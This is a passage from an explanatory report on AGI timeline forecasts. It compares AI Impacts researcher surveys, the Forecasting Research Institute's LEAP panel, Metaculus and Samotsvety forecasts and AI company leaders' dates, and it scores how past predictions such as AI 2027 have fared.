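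Still, the models do more than restate their builders' intuitions. Building one led Kokotajlo to accept a later date than his intuition gave him. Writing out the assumptions also let an outsider, titotal, find mistakes in them, which is hard to do with an intuition. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, accepts the flaws he found but defends using such models anyway. Using them seems reasonable for working out which assumptions matter, but much less so for choosing between 2028 and 2032.

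None of these models has a record of correct predictions. Kwa would like to test his model on earlier data but doubts that he can, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to challenge the influential models, as economists and climate scientists do with theirs, and to compare the predictions with events as they happen. Kokotajlo thinks the most useful new evidence would be a good study, every six months, of how much AI helps programmers. METR has found that such studies are difficult to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI for comparison.

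## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

A few people, most of whom had been arguing about AGI for years, chose the inputs for the best-known forecasting models. Surveys collect a much wider range of opinion. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned a standing panel of experts since the summer of 2025. Most of the dates respondents give for AGI are decades away, which is the best evidence that only a minority of experts expect it before 2030.

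### Who answered, and how far their dates moved

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited everyone it could trace who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question, and each was paid $50. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

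Most respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. A smaller group forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

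| Combined forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

The 2023 forecast also gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

The 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The larger sample probably doesn't explain the jump, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that including more conferences had no notable effect on opinion.

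Respondents' forecasts for particular abilities changed much less. For the 32 tasks covered by both surveys, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. A small change in opinion can move a distant date by many years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047 but 80% only in 2110. On a curve that flat, a rise of perhaps ten percentage points in the average probability is enough to bring the 50% date forward by 13 years.

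AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, passed its check in Lean the same month the survey results came out. The respondents answered a month before DeepSeek released R1, when few of them could have known how far reasoning models would go, so the survey is a poor guide to what they think now.

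The 15% response rate is another reason for caution. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years gave an average answer of 18%. If the researchers who ignored the invitation would have averaged 8%, the true figure for the whole field would be between 9% and 10%. Nobody knows whether their answers would have been lower, but Sarma and colleagues suspect that such surveys attract people who are optimistic about what the field can do. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. They were about as worried as everyone else about extremely bad outcomes, but they might still give different dates for HLMI.

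In a forum discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader doubted that such a broad group could all be experts, and another replied that the survey was simply meant to cover people who publish on machine learning. The survey's report acknowledges that these people know AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting. The survey is therefore good evidence of what the field believed in 2023, but much weaker evidence of when HLMI will arrive.

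### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asked for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received three periods, 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the chance of HLMI within each. The two groups were random halves of the same population, so their answers should agree. The median answers, taken from Adamczewski's tables, are far apart:

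| Question about HLMI, autumn 2023 | Time until a 10% chance | Time until a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| "In how many years?" | 5 years (2028) | 20 years (2043) |
| "How likely within this many years?" | 10 years (2033) | 40 years (2063) |

Researchers predict a wait twice as long when they are asked for probabilities instead of years. Earlier surveys found the same effect. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording gives better forecasts, so it gives them equal weight. One possible explanation is that people take the numbers in a question as a hint. Someone asked about the next 40 years may assume that 40 years is a sensible timeframe.

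This problem does not explain the 13-year move between surveys. Even the respondents who received the wording that tends to produce later dates put the 50% date 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts even more. In all three surveys up to 2023, researchers put full automation of occupations more than 60 years later than HLMI. Yet it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

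*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* considers several reasons why the forecasts for HLMI and full automation differed. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues undisturbed. People forecasting full automation had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through real jobs may have brought difficulties to mind. They may also have considered when machines would actually replace workers, although the question asked when this would be feasible. Computing and mathematics was the most common category among the last occupations they named, with 91 answers. It is their own line of work and the one where AI has since advanced fastest.

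Wording affected answers about dates much more than answers about extinction risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that when outcomes as bad as human extinction were asked about in four differently worded questions, the median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. But two reasonable descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates of 2047 and 2116, so anyone who quotes only one has chosen a framing, usually without knowing it. Adamczewski found that the 2047 date, for HLMI, has been reported far more widely.

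### From thousands of answers to one year

To produce a single forecast, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the probabilities for each year. Averaging the years themselves would distort the result, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among respondents who were asked for a year, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years away, while the mean was 1,310 years.

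A drawback of averaging probabilities is that a confident minority can move the result a great deal. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by some early date at 90%, 40%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The mean is 28%, but the median is 5%. For distant dates the effect reverses, because most people are nearly certain HLMI will have arrived by then, and the few who expect it much later or never pull the mean down. The mean therefore reaches low probabilities of HLMI at earlier dates than the median does, and high probabilities at later dates.

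Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 results, using the median and treating the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only (HLMI), mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only (full automation), mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

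The same answers can therefore produce a headline year of 2047 or 2073. Adamczewski's figure for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. He is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He would prefer people to stop quoting a single year. He summarizes the experts' view as full automation most likely becoming feasible between 2048 and 2103, but even this range doesn't show how much they disagree. The middle half of the experts gave automation by 2048 a chance of anywhere from 1% to 60%.

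Many AI researchers may not realise that they disagree about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When AI Impacts asked how much their views on HLMI differed from a typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

The choice of method also affects estimates for the years before 2030. Interpolating linearly between the mean forecast's 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031 gives HLMI roughly a one in six chance by 2030. This is surprisingly high for a survey that people cite as evidence that AGI is far away, particularly since HLMI includes physical work and is harder to reach than most versions of AGI. But a minority of researchers raises the figure considerably, with about 15% of those asked for probabilities putting the chance within ten years at 50% or more. The median researcher gave a 10% chance by 2028 or by 2033, depending on the question's wording.

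### Whether scaling is enough

The early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence is probably the one sceptics quote most, but it contains no date for the arrival of AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This is closer to a prediction about how AGI will come than about when, though people sometimes take it to mean that AGI won't come soon. A respondent who expected somebody to invent a new method in 2027 and build AGI with it in 2029 would have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100. The companies also aren't relying only on scaling. Abram Demski's count of past breakthroughs implies that another major change of method before 2030 is more likely than not, though Benson-Tilsen would dispute that count.

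It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. R1 was only weeks old, and they could have been thinking of larger pretraining runs, the new reinforcement learning, or both. Those who meant only pretraining were agreeing with what the companies had already concluded when they turned to reasoning models.

The result counts against Todd's argument for an early date, which depends on four existing trends continuing and requires no new idea. Three quarters of these researchers would probably have rejected that argument. They judged the method before most of the evidence about it existed, but their doubts may rest on weaknesses that AI still has, such as the lack of continual learning.

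### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample each time, so a change in its results can come from new opinions or from new people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, avoids this by surveying the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who earned that name by predicting geopolitical events exceptionally well. Their record is a reason to listen to them on many subjects, though nobody can have a record of forecasting AGI. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

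In the first wave, in summer 2025, the panel forecast AI's level in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9, and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered the question again in April and May 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Participants did change their minds, but mostly by small amounts, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer.

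The experts on the panel all follow AI closely and were looking at the same models, but they disagreed widely, which the panel's averages don't show. Sarma and colleagues report that when the 2025 panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter put it at about 30% or lower.

The panel's AGI dates also come from the 2026 wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

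The Forecasting Research Institute reports no figure for 2030, but its figures for other dates allow a rough estimate. If the chance were the same every year from May 2026 to the end of 2039, about 7% of the probability would fall before 2030. Multiplying by 80% gives about 6%. The experts may well think the yearly chance starts low and rises, which would lower the estimate further. Todd gives a 40% chance to his fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects in the next few years.

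Forecasting when a majority will agree that AGI exists is slightly different from forecasting when it will exist. With the first kind of forecast, the panel doesn't have to specify a test, and a company's announcement doesn't count as proof. But a majority might take years to accept that a system outperforms most professionals in every office occupation. The forecast date includes that delay, so each expert also has to guess how long the others will take to be convinced.

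Some of the panel's answers are hard to reconcile. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 on Silver's scale by 2040, making it at least as important as agriculture. Yet their median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Part of the difference comes from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very confident experts raise the mean. Some experts may also think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. Or the experts may judge AI's progress differently when asked about years than when asked about importance, much as AI Impacts' respondents did when asked about tasks and occupations.

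### What the 23% for rapid progress meant

In the panel's first report, the Forecasting Research Institute said the experts gave a 23% probability to "rapid" progress, one of several scenarios it had described for AI in 2030. Readers objected that the experts had instead forecast what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match to reality.

The two can be very different, as three imaginary experts show:

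| What the expert believes | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that a majority chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 23% of the panel will choose it, whatever happens | 23% | 0% |
| There is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it, and otherwise nobody will | 23% | 23% |
| There is a 46% chance that just over half will choose it, and otherwise nobody will | about 23% | 46% |

An average share of 23% is therefore consistent with any probability from zero to about 46% that a majority will choose the rapid scenario. A panellist can also choose the closest scenario without believing that everything in it has come true. According to an update on the forum copy of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement. In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely mirrors a rapid scenario that matches some of the listed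 claims. The update partly credits titotal, the physicist who had reviewed the code behind *AI 2027* and who also published a full account of the mistake.

After the correction, nobody can use the 23% as the experts' probability of anything like AGI by 2030, whether to argue that AGI is near or that it is far off. The correction doesn't make rapid progress less likely. The 2026 question about AGI is better designed because respondents directly estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree.

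### Why company leaders give earlier dates

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its president thinks AGI has already arrived. Differing definitions partly explain the gap between dates like these and 2050. A leader who announces AGI usually means that a very capable system exists, perhaps only inside the company. The panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale at an affordable price, and HLMI has to do physical work as well. These requirements could easily add several years, but it would be odd if they added 20.

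The gap for AI Impacts' surveys is partly due to the age of the answers, since the 2023 respondents had never seen a reasoning model. Age explains very little of the gap for the panel, whose members made their forecasts after Claude Opus 4.6 came out and while METR was testing Mythos.

People who work at AI companies also differ from other people in what they see and why they chose their jobs. In October 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff with the American public in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also think AI could take over at least four fifths of their own job by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

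Experience probably explains some of this. Among the staff, 59% said AI cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff do a lot of programming, which AI is unusually good at, and they can use models before anyone else. They could be right about their own jobs but wrong to expect the same for a nurse or a site manager. But people who think AGI is near are also more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, and their shares are worth more if investors agree with them. The survey does not separate what the staff have learned from what they believed when they applied.

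Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected more unemployment. The link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and the public. The two groups seem to agree fairly well on what would follow from very capable AI, and to differ mainly on how soon it will come.

The panel experts' median forecast is that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while the superforecasters expect this by 2028. Both dates are later than early 2027, when METR's recent trend would reach that milestone, but only by a few years at most. The typical expert then expects AGI to take another 20 years, until 2050. Most of the gap between that date and the companies' dates must therefore come from what the experts think happens after AI can do a day's programming by itself, and whether the remaining work is mostly similar or mostly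 of a kind that AI has barely begun to learn.

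## How forecasters moved their dates, and how they have scored

Nobody can tell yet whether 2030 or 2050 is the more accurate forecast for AGI. But some groups have been publishing forecasts for years, often explaining why they changed their dates, and many of their predictions about smaller steps can now be checked because the predicted dates have passed.

### The dates since 2022

The longest series comes from Metaculus, a website where people post forecasts, revise them at any time and earn points for accuracy. Two of its questions, both open since 2020, concern AGI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020). The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that a single system must do several things a typical college graduate can, including solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American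 university entrance test, from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), requires a system that can get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine and also assemble a model car from instructions.

The harder question matches most definitions of AGI poorly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system able to do most office work could fail the robotics part. A system that met every condition might still be unable to carry out long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

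Superforecasters gave much later dates than Metaculus in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran that year with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for "advanced AI", a milestone harder than one of the two Metaculus questions and easier than the other. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

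Less than three months later, eight members of Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Individual answers ranged from 20% to 40%. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that judges can't tell apart from a well-informed person with experts to consult. The group's members had previously given a 32% chance within 20 years. They attributed the change to thinking more about the subject, using the latest systems and relying less on statistical rules that ignore what AI can do.

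The groups behind the 1% and 31% forecasts were answering different questions, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members also acknowledged that they were more interested in AI to begin with. The gap can't come from one group being bad at forecasting, since both had excellent records on questions about current events.

Company leaders seldom attach a definition or a probability to their dates. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that within "two or three years" AI might resemble a well-educated person over an hour's conversation, according to a transcript in the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*. He later predicted a "country of geniuses", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The second prediction is for a far more capable system, so reading both as dates for AGI would wrongly suggest that he had pushed his forecast back by a year.

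80,000 Hours reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in autumn 2024 that AGI was at least ten years away, but by January 2025 expected it in three to five. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that his company knew how to build AGI, and in July 2026 that "we are, like, in the singularity now". Neither statement gives a date that anyone can check. In October 2025 he made a more specific prediction, of a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028.

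The Metaculus dates in the table are medians.

| When | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, general AI | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Tournament superforecasters: 2060 (median) |
| First half of 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | Samotsvety: 2041 (average of members' medians) |
| 2023 | | | Amodei: 2025 or 2026, for AI that resembles an educated person in conversation |
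| Late 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | Hassabis: 2034 at the earliest |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 | Amodei: 2027 or 2028, for "powerful capabilities"; Hassabis: 2028 to 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Altman: an AI researcher by 2028 |
| 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Amodei (January) and Hassabis (June): within a few years |

### What moved them

The biggest move on Metaculus came before anyone outside the companies had used a reasoning model. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the median forecast date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. The Decoder says advances in language models were the likely cause and mentions GPT-4. But about two thirds of the move had happened by the end of October 2022, before either ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out. New participants may also account for some of the move, since the number of forecasters on the easier question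 grew from about 20 in early 2020 to 747.

Forecasters next moved their dates after OpenAI announced o3's results. The Metaculus median for general AI went from January 2032 in December 2024 to April 2030 two months later. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, shows the effect more directly because it was open when the results were announced. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

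The dates moved later again during 2025. By October the median forecast for general AI was June 2033, more than three years later than in February. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) attributes the change to a growing belief that the first reasoning models' gains came mostly from expensive extra thinking, and less from reasoning skills that would carry over to other work.

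*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows named individuals, so its trends don't reflect changes in who is forecasting. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. The comparison is rough, because its author had to treat different definitions of AGI as equivalent and guess some of the ranges.

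The direction reversed between January and April 2026, when everyone in that comparison who changed their date moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project cited progress in coding agents as its main reason, along with METR's faster trend. AI's progress in mathematics had a similar effect on Patel in the autumn.

In November the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance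 of so large an effect by November had been below 4%. They were right to take the surprise seriously, but they based a large change on one heavily redacted report with a very uncertain estimate.

Despite these swings, the latest Metaculus median for general AI is only 11 months earlier than it was in spring 2023. The expected wait has halved, from eight and a half years to about four, mostly because time has passed. Forecasts on the easier question have done worse. Their median in spring 2023 was January 2026, which has passed without such a system, and the median has since slipped by 20 months. This may be partly because the criteria are awkward, since a single system has to pass every test.

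### Predictions that have come due

In October 2026, Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating it most. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey. The table combines results from these three sources with the LEAP panel's forecast for METR's time horizon.

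| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve a famous open problem in mathematics? | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% chance (superforecasters, 2022); 8.6% (experts) | Yes, in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
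| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest survey) | 80.9% |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem in 2025 | 2% (AI Digest survey) | 0.6% |

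The LEAP survey's forecast for METR's time horizon was out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and that METR measured one more than twice as long three days before the survey closed. In November METR put the 50% horizon at about a working week. If the 80% horizon is still roughly a fifth as long, it is now around eight hours.

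Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits her predictions from mid-January. By early March, her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon already looked too low.

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the LEAP panel, but AI still improved far faster than he forecast. He had also given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

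Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged low scores. On the early part of an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so models can score very low on a test when they are only a few such steps from solving most of it.

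These three misses count for less than three independent errors would. The olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem all involve mathematics with definite answers, so one underestimate of what reinforcement learning could do there explains all three. Outside that area, the errors went both ways. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, and underestimated them on tests of hacking and using a computer. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath for 2025 and the result was 40.7%, but some of them had already seen o3's score.

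Forecasters haven't always underestimated the pace of AI. In 2016, AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones in the first AI Impacts survey. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with what had happened by 2023 and found that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so a general distrust of new technology probably doesn't explain their errors on AI.

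### The optimists' record

The most detailed optimistic forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. By this measure, the world had covered 11 to 14 months of the scenario in the 16 months since its publication.

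*AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion. Progress on SWE-bench was slower than predicted, and the Chinese government has not, as far as the forecasters know, merged the country's AI projects into one. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent count made a year after publication, rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind. The others were only partly visible or too early to test.

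A single percentage for the pace depends on how the graders combine very different measures. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied more on benchmarks and data centres than on how much AI helps with real work, where the score was much lower. Lifland replied that the low score came mostly from a new, lower estimate of how much AI had helped at the start. In November he and his colleagues used METR's report to calculate that AI's help with research was five months ahead of the story. A measure that lagged far behind in August and was ahead three months later is too uncertain to support much of a forecast. The most important prediction, that automated research leads to superintelligence within months, hasn't been tested.

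Other optimists have been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September. The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025. Elon Musk was wrong that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the site also marks Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce that year as a miss. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, one success in five isn't a fair estimate of how often optimists are right.

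In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. At the end of that period, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* put the share at about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his prediction was too early for his own industry, though it was further off for others.

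Todd suggests that what company leaders say will happen in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. This rule is useful for correcting short-term claims about what models can do, but it would be a mistake to apply it to AGI. Musk's deadline passed almost a year ago, and AI still fails at ordinary jobs that many people do well.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This gives some support to people who doubt that test scores translate quickly into economic change. But the prediction was fairly safe, since one technology rarely changes national statistics much within 18 months.

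### From benchmarks to AGI

If forecasters keep underestimating how quickly AI will reach the milestones on the way to AGI, their dates for AGI itself may also be too late. The size of the error depends on why they were wrong. Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster expected AI to master FrontierMath in five years and to reach AGI in 25, but AI mastered FrontierMath in about one. If the forecaster misjudged only mathematics, and AI still needs the other 20 years to learn messier work, the expected date for AGI moves from 2050 to 2046. If all kinds of progress are five times as fast as the forecaster expected, AGI takes five years instead of 25 and arrives in 2030.

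Revenue is the best reason to think that AI has beaten forecasts outside mathematics too, because customers pay for work they find useful. The AI Digest's respondents, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the growth rates they expected would have led to only about $19 billion even from the correct one. However, much of the later growth came from coding, where answers are relatively easy to check, and AI's poor results on freelance projects and office work show that it has not advanced equally everywhere.

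In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can predict these scores accurately and still expect AGI in 2045 if they think the benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI describes disagreement over how much benchmarks leave out as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil.

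The 2022 tournament provides similar evidence, though it compared accuracy with views on long-term catastrophic risks instead of AGI dates. People who did well on the questions settled so far were neither more nor less worried about those risks. But on four AI questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts in the field. That is a good reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 1% forecast for AGI by 2030, even though the experts' forecast was only 9%.

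How much forecasters should correct their dates therefore depends on why they chose them. Those who chose a late date because they expected AI to be slow to master mathematics or programming should move it much earlier. The correction should be much smaller for those who based their date on how long AI will take to learn a job from experience, because few of the forecasting questions settled so far tested that ability.

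### Incentives, selection and herding

Company leaders have financial reasons to give early dates, but Todd found that their recent predictions about capabilities were more accurate than most. Their incentives are a reason to look for evidence behind each claim, and to be most careful with claims too vague to be proved wrong, such as Altman's about the singularity.

The tournament couldn't wait until 2060 to pay the winners, so for distant questions it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for coming close to what other skilled forecasters predict. That encourages careful thought, but it gives anyone who disagrees with the group little reason to keep doing so. Over the four months, the spread of the superforecasters' medians for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. There were only nine of those experts, so the growth may mean little. The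 superforecasters may have persuaded one another with good arguments, but the narrower spread doesn't show that they were more likely to be right.

The forecasts also depend on who takes part. The AI Digest found most of its respondents through its newsletter and social media, and three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Metaculus and Samotsvety also attract people who think AI is important. The tournament's superforecasters were less selected for that view, but they also knew less about AI, and training compute has already exceeded some of their forecasts. Todd and the AI Futures Project scored their own predictions, and outsiders might have chosen different questions.

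Well-known forecasters also tend to move their dates together. They moved them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. This is partly a reasonable response to the same news, but forecasters also influence each other. The writer who compared individual forecasters took other people's changes as evidence for changing dates too, and Kokotajlo lengthened one of his estimates out of respect for two colleagues. If ten forecasters move their dates after reading the same METR report, and some of them also move because the others did, a reader should not count their changes as ten independent pieces of evidence.
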